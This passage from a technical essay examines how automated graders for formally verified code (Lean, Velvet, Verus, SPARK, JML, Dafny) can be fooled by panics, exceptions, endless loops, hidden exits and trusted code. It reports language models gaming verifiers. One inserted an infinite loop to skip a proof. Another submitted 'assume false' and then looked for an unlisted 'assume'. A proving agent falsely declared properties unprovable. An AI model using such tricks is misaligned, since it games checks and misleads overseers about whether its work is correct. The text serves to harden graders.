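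### Lean's `panic!` counts as a return

The strict postcondition does not catch every failure in Lean. Besides `throw`, Lean has `panic!`, which a programmer can use even in a function whose type allows no exceptions. Such a function must still have a value in Lean's logic, so `panic!` is treated as the default value of the result type, such as 0 for numbers or the empty list for lists. At run time, `panic!` prints an error message and normally continues with that value. If the environment variable `LEAN_ABORT_ON_PANIC` is set, the process aborts instead.

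This rule is much less generous than Dafny's rule for `expect false`, which satisfies every postcondition. A square root function that consists of `panic! "unsupported"` is, for the purposes of the proof, a function that returns 0. It is correct only for n = 0, so the proof fails. But a submission can panic without penalty wherever the default value happens to be right. The following function adds up an array and reads one position too far:

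```lean
def sumAll (a : Array Int) : Int := Id.run do
  let mut s : Int := 0
  for i in [0 : a.size + 1] do
    s := s + a[i]!
  return s
```

The exclamation mark in `a[i]!` makes Lean panic if i is out of range. For the array [5, 7], the loop reads 5 and 7, then tries to read position 2, which does not exist. In Lean's logic, that last read gives 0, so the function returns 12, the correct sum. The extra 0 never changes the total, so the function provably meets its specification on every array. But the compiled program panics on every array, and if the environment variable is set, it never returns a sum.

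When `i` is out of range in `a[i]!`, neither `⇓` nor a termination proof catches the error, because in Lean's logic the function returns normally. Programmers can avoid this by writing `a[i]` without the exclamation mark, which Lean accepts only with a proof that `i` is in range. In Aeneas, an out-of-range index in Rust code gives `fail`, so a theorem that the function returns `ok` is false.

### Loom's separate settings for loops and exceptions

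*Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers* (Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2026) presents Loom, a Lean framework for building verifiers. Loom's users can count every exception as a failure, count every exception as a success, or write a condition that defines which exceptions are acceptable. For runs that never end, they can choose partial or total correctness.

For both exceptions and missing results, one value in the definition of the weakest precondition determines whether the outcome counts as failure. Loom represents a run that never ends as `none`, whose weakest precondition is true under partial correctness and false under total correctness. Similarly, the weakest precondition of an exception is false if exceptions count as failure and true if they count as success.

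The paper illustrates this with a toy language for bank accounts. Its `withdraw` function goes through a list of withdrawals and subtracts each from the balance. Without the two lines that subtract the amount and move on to the next item, the loop runs forever, but the function still verifies under partial correctness. Total correctness requires the function's author to name a quantity that decreases on each pass, but the broken loop has no such quantity.

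A later version throws the exception "Insufficient funds" if a withdrawal exceeds the balance. When exceptions count as failures, the author has to prove that this never happens, which is possible because the precondition requires the balance to cover the whole list. Suppose the balance is 100 and the withdrawals are 30 and 50. The balance starts 20 above the sum of the remaining withdrawals and stays 20 above, since each withdrawal reduces both by the same amount. The next withdrawal is therefore never larger than the balance. The loop invariant expresses this fact for all lists, which lets the verifier rule out the exception.

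Counting exceptions as successes is useful for finding bugs. The user asks Loom to prove the postcondition "false" for at least one way of making the program's open choices. No normal return can satisfy "false", so the proof succeeds only if some choice leads to an exception. In a grader, this setting would let a single `throw` satisfy every specification.

The two settings are independent. Gladshtein and colleagues even give the combination of total correctness with exceptions as successes as an example of how to select a mode. The four combinations of the simple settings treat two worthless submissions as follows:

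| Endless loops | Exceptions | Body that throws at once | Body that loops forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed (partial) | success | passes | passes |
| allowed (partial) | failure | fails | passes |
| forbidden (total) | success | passes | fails |
| forbidden (total) | failure | fails | fails |

Only the proof mode in the last row protects a grader from abort-based loopholes. The label "total correctness" on a tool's setting doesn't guarantee this protection, since in Loom it refers only to termination.

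The setting can also be hard to see in the theorem. Loom selects a mode through type class instances that Lean fills in automatically, depending on which namespaces the file has opened. The same line of text, with the same program and postcondition, can therefore express partial correctness in one file and total correctness in another. A grader that compares the submitted theorem with the frozen one as text would miss the difference. It would have to compare the theorems after Lean has filled in the instances, or supply the surrounding file itself. Aeneas's theorem is easier to inspect because `ok` is part of the statement.

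### Velvet and the results of WybeCoder

Velvet is a verifier built on Loom, with a syntax similar to Dafny's. Unlike Dafny, it doesn't require termination by default. Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Velvet* with an integer square root program that counts up from zero until the square exceeds the input. Without the line that increases the counter, the program never returns, but its proof still succeeds, and would do so even if the postcondition were "false".

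A single option switches Velvet to total correctness. The author then has to supply a decreasing quantity for each loop. In this program the quantity is x + 1 - i, where x is the input and i is the counter. For x = 10, it starts at 11 and falls by one on each pass. If the counter never changes, the quantity stays at 11, and Velvet leaves the author with a goal that cannot be proved.

WybeCoder is a system in which language models write Velvet programs together with their invariants and proofs. Its best configuration, which used Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 74.1% of the tasks in Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming problems, and 62.1% of a version of Clever translated into Velvet. These results rest on total correctness as far as loops are concerned. Gloeckle and colleagues state that they take termination into account, and the Heapsort program they publish, like the examples in their prompt,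 begins with these lines:

```lean
set_option loom.semantics.termination "total"
set_option loom.semantics.choice "demonic"
```

"Demonic" means that the postcondition must hold for every choice a nondeterministic program might make. There is no option for exceptions, and the Velvet paper describes a language without them. Its monad supports only nondeterministic choice and nontermination, so a model could not pass by throwing an exception.

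The termination setting also affects how to read the Verina score. Some of Verina's specifications are impossible to meet, so WybeCoder lets the model prove that a permitted input exists for which no output is correct, and counts this as a solution. All but one of the models proved 12 specifications impossible. Under partial correctness, an endless loop would have counted as a solution to every task, including those 12.

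Using this setup as a grader leaves two gaps, because the prompt asks the model for a complete file, including the options, and Velvet defaults to partial correctness. A submission that omitted the termination line would be checked only for partial correctness unless something else caught the omission. The grader should write that line itself and reject any attempt to change it.

The other gap is `panic!`. The prompt tells models to read arrays with `a[i]!` and calls the exclamation mark crucial, so the summing function above would meet its specification in Velvet too if it were rewritten with a `while` loop. The Heapsort proof similarly relies on the fact that, in Lean's logic, `set!` leaves an array unchanged when the index is out of bounds, although the compiled program panics. WybeCoder's proofs thus establish that the loops end and that the results are right under Lean's rules for default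 values, but not, in general, that no array access panics.

According to VERSE lab's *Velvet*, the current release of Velvet supports `Option` and exceptions, alone or combined with state. A grader that upgrades to it can no longer rely on the language having no `throw`, so it has to require that exceptions and missing results count as failures.

### The Verus proof that looped forever

A language model has exploited a verifier that checked for panics but not for termination. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which describes a project that generated millions of Verus programs as training data, reports the case in its discussion of how models cheat.

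The task was to compute the running maximum of a list. For the list [3, 1, 4], the answer is [3, 3, 4]. The program computed this list correctly in an ordinary loop, but it lacked the loop invariants needed to prove that the list was right. Just before returning, it did this:

```rust
loop {
    assert(true);
}
result
```

No run gets past the endless loop, so Verus had nothing to prove about the returned value and accepted the program. The compiled code would compute the correct answer but never return it. The model had added the loop to avoid proving that the list was correct. With the same loop, Verus would also accept a program that computed the wrong answer or computed nothing.

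A panic in the same place would have failed, but the submission passed because Verus did not check termination at the time.

The project removed such programs from its data. The paper warns that without this filtering, a model trained on its own output cheats more and more, and that smaller models are especially prone to this. Verus later began to require a `decreases` clause on every loop, and the project encountered this change when it updated its data to the fall 2025 release. The researchers had a language model add the missing clauses and adapt the programs to other changes in Verus, then verified everything again. Of about 7.7 million programs, 6.9 million remained. The losses do not measure how many programs exploited the loophole, since the project also lost legitimate programs that the model could not repair.

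The new requirement stops the loop above, but it is not a full proof of termination. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* calls it "a lint, not a complete guarantee", where a lint is a check that catches common mistakes. Verus' proof that a function terminates assumes that every function it calls also terminates. If a submission calls a trusted helper that loops forever, the caller passes the check but the program never returns.

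An author can also turn off the termination check for a function, a module or a whole crate with the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`. A grader has to reject this attribute in submissions, just as it has to keep the `allow_panic` feature off. Whoever writes the grader also has to make sure that the helpers it provides terminate, either by proving it or by keeping them simple enough to inspect.

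In Aeneas, by contrast, if a translated helper can loop forever on some input, its result there is `div`, and so is the result of any function that calls it with that input. The theorem about the caller then cannot be proved. This protection covers only translated code. For a function that Aeneas cannot translate, the grader has to supply a model of its behaviour, and the theorem is only as reliable as that model.

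## Contracts that limit exceptions and require a result

The strict proof modes treat every exception as a failure. That suits the integer square root, since every natural number has one, but not a parser. A parser that converts strings to numbers has to report an error on a string like "4x". The grader could exclude such strings with a precondition, but the verifier would then not check how the program handles them. If handling bad input is part of the task, the specification has to define when the program may fail and when it must return a result.

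SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language, has detailed contracts for this purpose. Its developer, AdaCore, added the main ones in release 24. Before that, SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, accepted a `raise` statement only if it could prove that no run would reach it. According to AdaCore's *SPARK, Beyond Normal Termination* (2023), users wanted to verify defensive code that raises exceptions on purpose. Ada's standard library also uses exceptions to report problems, and preconditions that rule out every failure are hardly feasible for file operations.

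### A parser with three exceptions

AdaCore's example is a procedure, `Parse_Natural`, that reads a string S and stores the number it spells in Res. With the notation simplified, its contract is:

```ada
procedure Parse_Natural (S : String; Res : out Natural) with
  Post => S'Length > 0 and then All_Digits (S)
          and then Res = Value_Of (S),
  Exceptional_Cases =>
    (Empty_Input     => S'Length = 0,
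     Unexpected_Char => not All_Digits (S),
     Overflow        => Value_Of (S) > Integer'Last);
```

`Value_Of` is a ghost function that computes the number with no upper limit and counts every non-digit character as 0. `Integer'Last` is the largest machine integer, 2,147,483,647. `Exceptional_Cases` lists the exceptions that may leave the procedure and gives each one an exceptional postcondition.

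The body first checks whether the string is empty. It then goes through the characters from left to right, multiplying the number so far by 10 and adding the next digit. For "42" it returns 42. It raises `Empty_Input` for the empty string, `Unexpected_Char` for "4x" and `Overflow` for "2147483648", which is one too large.

Now suppose the grader had written a single permissive case, `Exceptional_Cases => (others => True)`, where `others` stands for any exception. This body would verify:

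```ada
begin
   raise Overflow;
end Parse_Natural;
```

The postcondition applies only to normal returns, and the exceptional postcondition is true, so it imposes no requirement. SPARK also does not require the body to set Res before raising an exception, because a numeric parameter may stay unset when the procedure exits that way.

With the listed conditions, GNATprove has to show that `Value_Of (S) > Integer'Last` holds for every string, and "42" is a counterexample. Raising a different exception does not help, because "42" is not empty and contains only digits. For any string that represents a number in range, all three conditions are false, so the procedure cannot raise any exception.

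The conditions may overlap. The string "x99999999999" contains a bad character and has too large a value, so the contract permits either exception. This lets an honest author check for problems in any order.

AdaCore's contract still allows a body that loops forever, because GNATprove does not check that a procedure terminates unless the contract requires it. The grader can require it by adding `Always_Terminates`. The honest solution meets this requirement because its loop runs once per character and then ends. But `Always_Terminates` alone would not rule out the body that raises `Overflow` immediately. *Subprograms*, the chapter of AdaCore's current SPARK manual that defines these contracts, counts a run that raises an exception as having completed.

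### "Raises only if" and "raises whenever"

A sentence such as "the parser raises an exception if the string is invalid" can mean two different things. It can mean that the parser raises an exception *only if* the string is invalid, so that valid strings never cause one. Or it can mean that the parser raises an exception *whenever* the string is invalid, so that it never returns a number for "4x". Each claim rules out a different bad program:

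| Body | Raises only if S is invalid | Raises whenever S is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| raises an exception at once | false | true |
| parses valid strings, returns 0 for all others | true | false |
| AdaCore's parser | true | true |

The "only if" claim closes the abort loophole. The "whenever" claim stops a program from inventing results for bad input.

In SPARK, `Exceptional_Cases` expresses the "only if" claim. The "whenever" claim follows from the normal postcondition, so it needs no separate clause. For the input "4x", the postcondition would require every character to be a digit, which no return value can make true. The procedure therefore cannot return normally, and if it must terminate and cannot exit the program, it can only raise an exception.

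An "only if" condition does not protect the grader if the program can make it true by doing nothing. In another of AdaCore's examples, a procedure tries to connect a network socket. It requires that the socket is not yet connected, and it may raise `Socket_Error` only if the socket is still not connected at the end. A body that raises `Socket_Error` without trying to connect satisfies this contract. A related procedure takes a maximum number of attempts, and a body that makes no attempts satisfies that contract too. If the maximum is 0, which means "keep trying", the contract also permits an endless loop.

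These contracts work well for AdaCore's purpose of telling callers what state the socket is in. A grader would need a condition that depends on events outside the submission's control. For example, trusted network code could count refused attempts in a ghost variable, and the contract could permit the error only after the required number of refusals.

The condition for raising an exception can also require the program to identify what caused it. In AdaCore's *Subprogram Contracts*, a procedure adds 1 to every element of an array and may raise `Overflow` only if a global variable then holds the position of an element that already has the largest possible value. If there is no such element, the procedure cannot satisfy its contract by raising `Overflow`.

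### Program exits and SPARK's defaults

An exception contract does not cover a call that ends the whole process. Older SPARK documentation treated such an exit as non-termination, so `Always_Terminates` ruled it out. AdaCore's *SPARK 26 Release Notes* introduce a separate contract, `Program_Exit`, with a condition that must hold when the program exits. In the current manual, a run that exits the program counts as completed, just like one that raises an exception, so `Always_Terminates` no longer rules out exits, but they are still forbidden by default. If a procedure has no `Program_Exit` contract and calls one that does, GNATprove requires a proof that the call will not exit the program. This check depends on the called procedure's contract, so the grader has to make sure every trusted procedure that can exit the program declares it.

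SPARK 26 also introduced `Exit_Cases`, which assigns a kind of ending to each class of input. For the parser, a grader could write:

```ada
Exit_Cases =>
  (S'Length = 0      => (Exception_Raised => Empty_Input),
   Valid_Natural (S) => Normal_Return,
   others            => Exception_Raised)
```

`Valid_Natural (S)` means that S is a nonempty string of digits whose value is in range. The middle line forbids both exceptions and exits for valid strings. GNATprove checks that the explicit conditions never overlap, but AdaCore's rules do not require them to cover every input. Without the last line, a string such as "4x" would match no case, and `Exit_Cases` would not restrict how the run ends. `Exit_Cases` applies only to runs that end, so the contract still needs `Always_Terminates`.

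Several of SPARK's defaults are strict, but not all:

| What the contract omits | What GNATprove then permits |
|---|---|
| `Exceptional_Cases` on an ordinary procedure | no exceptions |
| `Exceptional_Cases` on a `No_Return` procedure | any exception |
| `Program_Exit` | no exits |
| the condition after `Program_Exit` | exits in any state |
| `Always_Terminates` on a procedure | endless loops |
| the postcondition | any result |

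AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts* describes the strict default for exceptions. A `No_Return` procedure never returns normally, so it should not be the main procedure of a task. A submission may define helper procedures whose contracts allow any exception, but GNATprove must still show that the main procedure's frozen contract permits any exception that escapes the procedure.

In SPARK, even a permissive exception contract does not cover run-time errors. AdaCore shows a version of the array procedure that has no check for large elements. Its contract allows it to raise `Constraint_Error`, Ada's exception for overflow, under the condition "true", but GNATprove still reports that the addition might overflow. The contract covers only exceptions from explicit `raise` statements, so SPARK code can use the loophole only if it contains one.

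The compiler can turn preconditions and postconditions into run-time checks, but it ignores `Exceptional_Cases`, `Exit_Cases`, `Program_Exit` and `Always_Terminates`. Running the program with assertions enabled therefore does not test those four.

### The same claims in other languages

The Java Modeling Language (JML) adds contracts to Java programs. Its clause `signals (E e) P` allows a method to end with an exception of type E only if P holds. The clause `signals_only` lists the types of exception that the method may throw.

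JML's defaults are much more permissive than SPARK's. As the tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for JML, explains, a contract without a `signals_only` clause permits every `RuntimeException`, a large family that includes `IllegalArgumentException`. A missing `signals` clause counts as "true". Consider a Java version of the square root task:

```java
//@ requires n >= 0;
//@ ensures \result >= 0 && isRoot(\result, n);
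public int isqrt(int n) {
    throw new IllegalArgumentException();
}
```

Under these defaults, the method satisfies its contract whatever `isRoot` means. Adding the clause `signals_only \nothing` closes the loophole, since OpenJML rejects an explicit `throw` in a method that has it. Like SPARK, OpenJML is stricter about accidental failures. Even without exception clauses, it reports array accesses that might be out of range and references that might be null.

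To specify that a method raises an exception whenever C holds, OpenJML's *Multiple Behaviors* splits the contract into cases. A case with the precondition C and the postcondition "false" forbids a normal return on those inputs. JML's keyword for such cases is `exceptional_behavior`, and its keyword for cases in which the method may not throw is `normal_behavior`. A grader would put all valid inputs under `normal_behavior`.

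Overlapping cases can make a JML contract impossible to meet. Suppose one case requires `Unexpected_Char` whenever the string contains a bad character, and another requires `Overflow` whenever the string's value is too large. For "x99999999999", the method would have to throw both. SPARK's `Exceptional_Cases` avoids this problem because its conditions permit exceptions without requiring them.

JML also leaves out Java's `Error` classes, such as `OutOfMemoryError`, because they mostly represent failures a program cannot recover from. But a submission can throw an `Error` itself, so a grader cannot rely on `signals` clauses to detect `throw new Error()`.

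An early JML library from Iowa State University specifies a method called `abort`, which ends the process without returning or throwing. Its contract sets both the normal and the exceptional postcondition to "false" and includes the clause `diverges true`, which permits the method never to complete. JML thus classifies an exit as divergence. The `diverges` clause defaults to "false", so a contract that omits it does not permit an exit.

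C has no exceptions, so ACSL, the specification language of the C verifier Frama-C, does not need to handle them. Its `exits` clause gives a condition that must hold if the function ends the process by calling `exit`, and its `terminates` clause specifies the inputs on which the function must not run forever. A grader can write `exits \false` and `terminates \true` in the frozen contract so that neither clause depends on a default.

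In Nagini, a verifier for Python, the clause `Exsures(E, P)` means the same as JML's `signals`. Verification fails if a function raises an exception it doesn't declare. Termination requires a separate annotation, `MustTerminate`.

The Move Prover checks smart contracts written in the language Move. By default, a function with the clause `aborts_if C` must abort when C holds and must not abort otherwise. With `aborts_if_is_partial`, the function must still abort whenever C holds but may also abort on other inputs, so the clause no longer gives a grader the needed guarantee against other aborts. A function with no `aborts_if` clause may abort on any input unless `aborts_if_is_strict` is on. An author can require that a function never abort by writing `aborts_if false`.

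| Language | "Fails only if C" | "Fails whenever C" | With no such clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK | `Exceptional_Cases` | `Post` that excludes C, or `Exit_Cases` | exceptions forbidden |
| JML | `signals` | `exceptional_behavior` | runtime exceptions permitted |
| ACSL | `exits` | `ensures \false` for inputs with C | better to write `exits \false` |
| Nagini | `Exsures` | `Ensures` that excludes C | exceptions forbidden |
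| Move Prover | `aborts_if` | `aborts_if` | aborts permitted |

Proving that a program fails whenever C holds also requires proving that it terminates, because it could otherwise loop forever on those inputs. The exception is Move, where one clause states the claim directly.

### Must-return specifications

A must-return specification defines the inputs for which the program must return a successful result. Let V be the set of valid inputs and Q the postcondition. For every x in V, the program run on x must return some y such that Q(x, y) holds. For a sequential function, this is total correctness with V as the precondition, except that the program must also accept inputs outside V. The rest of the contract governs what it does with them.

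`Parse_Natural` meets such a specification once its contract includes `Always_Terminates`. A call with any valid string then completes, so it returns, raises an exception or exits the program. It cannot exit the program, because the contract has no `Program_Exit`, and it cannot raise an exception, because the contract permits only three and their conditions are all false for a valid string. It therefore returns, and the postcondition guarantees that the result is the number the string represents.

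A grader using SPARK can avoid writing the must-return requirement by posing the task as a function. An ordinary function, unlike a procedure, must always return normally. It cannot have an exception contract, and GNATprove checks its termination by default. AdaCore gives a version of `To_Natural` that calls `Parse_Natural` and has the precondition `Valid_Natural (S)`. It contains no exception handler, so GNATprove has to prove that the call never raises an exception, which follows from the three conditions.

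### Servers that never finish

A server normally runs until someone shuts it down, so "it returns a correct result" does not describe what it should do. The corresponding requirement is that each request eventually receives a correct answer. Temporal logic, which describes how a system's state changes over time, can express this:

> always: if request i arrives with input x, then eventually the server sends a reply y to request i, and Q(x, y) holds.

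*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) translates specifications into Verus from TLA+, a language that engineers at Amazon Web Services, MongoDB and elsewhere use to model distributed systems. The paper distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "The server never sends a wrong reply" is a safety property, and a server that halts on startup satisfies it. Safety therefore corresponds to partial correctness, and a grader needs a liveness property to close the loophole.

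Liveness proofs usually need a fairness assumption. TLA+ permits steps in which nothing changes, so a model may allow the server to sit idle forever. Weak fairness rules this out by assuming that if an action stays possible, it eventually happens.

That assumption can hide an abort. If the model includes a fairness assumption for the action "send the reply", the proof takes for granted that the code that implements the action does not panic. One remedy is to have the submission prove total correctness for the function that handles a single request, and to use the temporal proof only for the loop and the scheduling around it. The grader also has to keep submissions from changing or adding to the fairness assumptions, because otherwise a submission could assume that every request gets an answer.

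Strelbytska and colleagues prove properties of the translated models and leave the connection to real server code for future work. Their proofs therefore do not rule out a panic in an implementation. An earlier project, Anvil, made that connection in Verus for programs that manage Kubernetes clusters.

### A function that always returns an error

A server could also pass by answering every request with an error message if the specification requires only that each request receives an answer. Similarly, if a grader forbids exceptions and exits, a sequential function can still return normally every time with a value that means "failed".

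Suppose `To_Natural` returns an optional number, a record with a flag `Present` and, if the flag is true, a value `Val`. The following postcondition looks reasonable:

```ada
Post => (if To_Natural'Result.Present
         then To_Natural'Result.Val = Value_Of (S))
```

The contract requires only that any number the function returns be right, so a body of `return (Present => False);`, which returns no number, satisfies it for every string. This body also terminates and raises no exception, so neither a panic-freedom check nor a total-correctness mode would reject it.

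AdaCore's own contract for this function closes the gap by tying the flag to the input:

```ada
Post => To_Natural'Result.Present = Valid_Natural (S)
        and then (if Valid_Natural (S)
                  then To_Natural'Result.Val = Value_Of (S))
```

For "42", `Valid_Natural` is true, so `Present` must be true and the value must be 42. The body that always reports failure now violates the postcondition. For "4x", `Valid_Natural` is false, so the function must report failure. The equality expresses both claims from the table of parsers, with error values instead of exceptions.

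AdaCore's body for this function calls `Parse_Natural` and catches any exception with a handler that returns `Present => False`. To verify the handler, GNATprove must establish that the string was invalid. It can derive this from the exceptional postconditions of `Parse_Natural`, since an empty string, a bad character and a value that is too large each make `Valid_Natural` false. If `Parse_Natural` had the contract `others => True`, GNATprove could infer nothing about the string in the handler, and the proof would fail. A permissive contract on a trusted helper can therefore make an honest solution impossible to verify.

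The repair works only if the definition of `Valid_Natural` is part of the frozen specification. Otherwise, a submission could redefine it as "false" and again return an error for every string.

A model can also report failure in the proof instead of the program. Strelbytska and colleagues let their proving agent declare that a property is false, because some TLA+ specifications do contain errors. They note that the agent can misuse this option to avoid a hard proof, so a second model reviews each claim and tries to reproduce the counterexample. In one run the reviewer rejected the claim, and the agent then proved the property.

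### What must-return specifications cost

Such specifications take more work to write and prove. According to AdaCore, SPARK originally ignored termination because it can be hard to prove and may not be what users care about. In a large program, the lists of permitted exceptions can also grow long as they spread from each procedure to its callers.

For a grader, the extra writing can be small. The keyword `others` covers all exceptions at once, and it can carry a real condition instead of "true":

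```ada
Exceptional_Cases => (others => not Valid_Natural (S)),
Always_Terminates
```

These two lines, together with the normal postcondition, require a correct result for every valid string. The grader must define validity once but need not predict which exceptions a submission will use.

The extra proof work is a more serious objection, because for some tasks it is most of the work. For example, a function might look for a factor of n, meaning a divisor other than 1 and n. Proving that any factor it returns is correct takes one division. To rule out a function that always returns "none", the specification must also require that it returns "none" only if n has no factor, so for n = 91 the function has to find 7 or 13.

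An honest solution might try every integer from 2 to the square root of n. It needs a loop invariant stating that no number tried so far divides n, and a proof that if n has a factor above its square root, it has another below it. The weaker specification required neither, but without them verification doesn't show that the function searches at all.

A grader can reduce this burden by requiring a result on fewer inputs. SPARK supports this for termination. `Always_Terminates` accepts a condition, and GNATprove checks termination only for inputs that satisfy it. But a submission can then fail to return a result on every other input. The grader can also require evidence of failure, as in the array example, if that evidence is easier to check than the search.

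Language models can now do much of the proving. For temporal properties, Strelbytska and colleagues' automatic translator produced 5,160 usable problems, and agents running Anthropic's Opus proved 3,094 of them. The agents also proved 492 of 500 problems that language models had translated, but the researchers had drawn those 500 from problems already proved in the automatic translation. Both sets mix liveness with safety properties, so the results do not show how much harder liveness is to prove.

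Like panic-freedom, a must-return requirement exposes specifications that no program can meet, because every submission fails. One verified submission proves that the specification can be met on every permitted input.

This benefit does not extend to trusted code, whose body the verifier never checks. If the grader supplies a trusted function with an impossible contract, GNATprove may derive false conclusions from it, which can invalidate the proof of every function that calls it. By default, GNATprove adds guards that apply such a contract only to inputs on which the program calls the function, but AdaCore warns users not to rely on these guards.

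## Forbidding exit, expect and raise in submissions

A contract can restrict only the aborts that the verifier checks for. Dafny's verifier assumes the condition of every `expect` statement, so no postcondition can rule out `expect false`. The grader therefore needs a source check alongside the verifier. This check parses the submission, compares it with the file that the grader supplied, and rejects any forbidden constructs that the model added. A submission earns credit only if it passes both the verifier and the source check.

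### Comparing the submission with the supplied file

The comparison matters even if the submission contains nothing suspicious. In one episode that Ma and colleagues recorded, a model had to add loop invariants to a program that removes odd numbers from an array. Its third attempt was essentially an empty file. Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove, but the audit rejected the attempt because the method and its postconditions were gone.

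Their audit extracts the signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and type declarations from both files and compares the parsed content of each clause. A submission may change the formatting, rename a local variable or reorder independent clauses, but it may not weaken a postcondition, add a precondition or delete a `decreases` clause.

Another approach is to let the model write only parts of the file. Bursuc and colleagues mark gaps in each task, ask the model for one block of text per gap, and insert the blocks into a fixed template. The model never touches the specification, but it might still be able to remove it. Suppose the template has a gap for helper functions, then the specification of `Isqrt`, then a gap for the body. A model could fill the two gaps so that the assembled file looks like this:

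```dafny
/*                                  // end of the first block
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
*/                                  // start of the second block
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
{ return 0; }
```

The specification is now a comment, and the new `Isqrt` has no postcondition. A text comparison would still find every line of the specification in the file, but a parser would find a method without a postcondition. A grader that parsed each block separately would reject the first block for its unclosed comment. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated this trick, but no model used it in their experiments.

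The check should ignore constructs that the task's author wrote, since a supplied library may contain legitimate axioms. The choice of baseline file therefore matters. In the Verus tasks of Bursuc and colleagues, the body to be filled in initially contains `assume(false); unreached()`, a placeholder that lets the unsolved task compile. A grader that used this file as its baseline would treat `assume(false)` as the author's own and might accept the task unsolved. Their script avoids this by checking only the blocks that the model generated. Ma and colleagues remove the method bodies and discard any task that still contains a way around the verifier, which excluded 7 DafnyBench programs.

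### Searching text and parsing code

In Dafny, `expect` is a reserved word, and the language has no macros that could disguise it. The grader can therefore find every direct use by removing comments and string literals, then searching for `expect` as a whole word. It has to reject the word whatever follows it, because `expect 1 > 2` halts the program just as `expect false` does. A substring search of the raw text would wrongly flag a comment such as "we expect n to be small" or a variable called `expected`.

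Rust is harder because a program can give a function a new name or hide a call in a macro:

```rust
use std::process::exit as done;

macro_rules! finish {
    () => { std::process::abort() }
}
```

Strelbytska and colleagues list the same two ways to hide unproved assumptions. One of their examples imports Verus's `admit`, which accepts the current goal without proof, under the name `shh`. Another defines a macro `m` that expands to `assume(false)`.

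Parsing alone does not catch every forbidden call. A checker that looks for calls to a function named `exit` misses `done(0)` when `done` is an alias for `exit`. Rust parsers also commonly leave the body of a macro as a list of uninterpreted words, so a checker that looks only at parsed calls misses an `abort` inside a macro. A word search would find both names, but it would miss an imported package whose functions call `exit` internally. The most reliable method is to expand all macros, resolve each name to its full path as the compiler does, and then look for `std::process::exit`. The grader also has to restrict which packages a submission may import.

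Crude text processing can also damage honest programs. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) found in *DafnyPro* that 70 of DafnyBench's 782 task files did not compile, because the scripts that removed the original proof annotations had broken them. They repaired all 70 with a tool based on Dafny's own parser. The repair raised the share of programs that two Claude models could verify, by 3.6 percentage points for one model and 4.0 for the other.

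### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

A list of forbidden constructs protects the grader only if it is complete. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit's search for forbidden constructs is "only as strong as the construct list". Their comparison of specifications doesn't have this weakness, because the grader has the exact specification to compare against.

A list of permitted constructs extends that advantage to the code. For the integer square root, a grader could permit variable declarations, assignments, arithmetic, `if`, `while`, `return`, and calls to methods defined in the submission or the supplied file, as well as `invariant`, `decreases`, `assert` and lemmas with proofs. It would reject `expect`, `assume`, external declarations and any halting statement that a later version of Dafny might add, without having to name them. Verus already applies this principle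 to library calls by rejecting functions that have no contract.

If a permitted list is too short, legitimate programs fail, and the grader's developers can notice and extend it. Omissions from a forbidden list may go unnoticed, because they let programs that exploit a loophole pass. A grader for small, self-contained tasks can keep a permitted list short, but for large Rust projects the list would have to cover much of the language and its standard library.

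Either list is specific to one version of the language. Strelbytska and colleagues fix a single Verus release for their benchmark because Verus changes its syntax between releases, and a later release compiles none of their tasks. An upgrade could also add a new way to halt.

Neither kind of list catches misuse of ordinary constructs. The Verus program that looped forever before returning its result contained only `loop` and `assert(true)`, which legitimate programs also need. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* trained each round's model on programs from earlier rounds, so a missed exploit of this kind could spread from one round to the next.

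### A model considers a gap in the list

Another episode from Ma and colleagues shows how a model can respond to an incomplete list. The task included a method `q` that takes two natural numbers, x and y, where y exceeds x by more than 2, and must return a natural number whose square lies strictly between them. No program can do this for every permitted input. For example, no square lies strictly between 4 and 8, since 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. The model identified the problem and submitted the body `assume false;`. Dafny reported success. The audit rejected the submission for using `assume false` and for dropping a method heading that the audit treated as part of the frozen specification. The submission scored lower than submitting nothing would have.

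In its next turn, the model quoted a list of forbidden constructs: `assume false`, `admit`, `sorry` and `:- assume`. Because the list named `assume false` specifically, the model reasoned that "regular `assume` might be allowed". It then drafted a search loop followed by `assume x < z*z < y`, but noted that this might count as unsound. It reached the length limit before submitting anything.

The episode therefore doesn't show whether a plain `assume` would have passed. Ma and colleagues describe their audit as covering unchecked assumptions in general, so the program may check for more than the list the model quoted. It is also a single episode, from an early stage of training, on a task with no honest solution. But it does show a model treating only what a ban explicitly names as forbidden.

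The quoted list doesn't contain `expect` either. `q` would verify with `expect false` as its body, just as it did with `assume false`, but the compiled program would halt on every input.

During training, submissions that failed the audit became rare. On DafnyBench, the failure rate started between 10% and 45%, depending on model size, and fell to nearly zero for the largest model. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stops trying these loopholes once they no longer earn reward. That is plausible for the loopholes the audit covers, but the failure rate would not show a switch to a construct that the audit does not check.

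### Exits hidden in helpers and trusted code

A grader that checks only the body of the main method would miss an abort in a helper:

```dafny
method Stop()
  ensures false
{
  expect false;
}

method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
  Stop();
  return 0;
}
```

Both methods verify. `Stop` satisfies its postcondition, `false`, because it never returns, and after the call the verifier can derive anything from `false`. `Isqrt` does not contain the word `expect`, so the check has to cover everything the model added.

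Trusted code is harder to deal with because the verifier never looks at the body. In Verus, the attribute `external_body` tells the verifier to accept a function's contract as it stands:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn finish() -> (r: u32)
    ensures false
{
    std::process::exit(0)
}
```

A square root function that calls `finish()` verifies no matter what it returns afterwards. Strelbytska and colleagues give a similar example that uses an untrue trusted lemma with the postcondition "false". The contract of `finish`, however, is true under partial correctness, because a function that never returns satisfies any postcondition. A reviewer who checks only whether each trusted contract is correct could approve `finish`. The grader should therefore reject every trusted body that a submission adds, even if its contract is true.

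Other languages have similar openings:

| Language | Ends a run without a normal result | Can hide an exit from the verifier |
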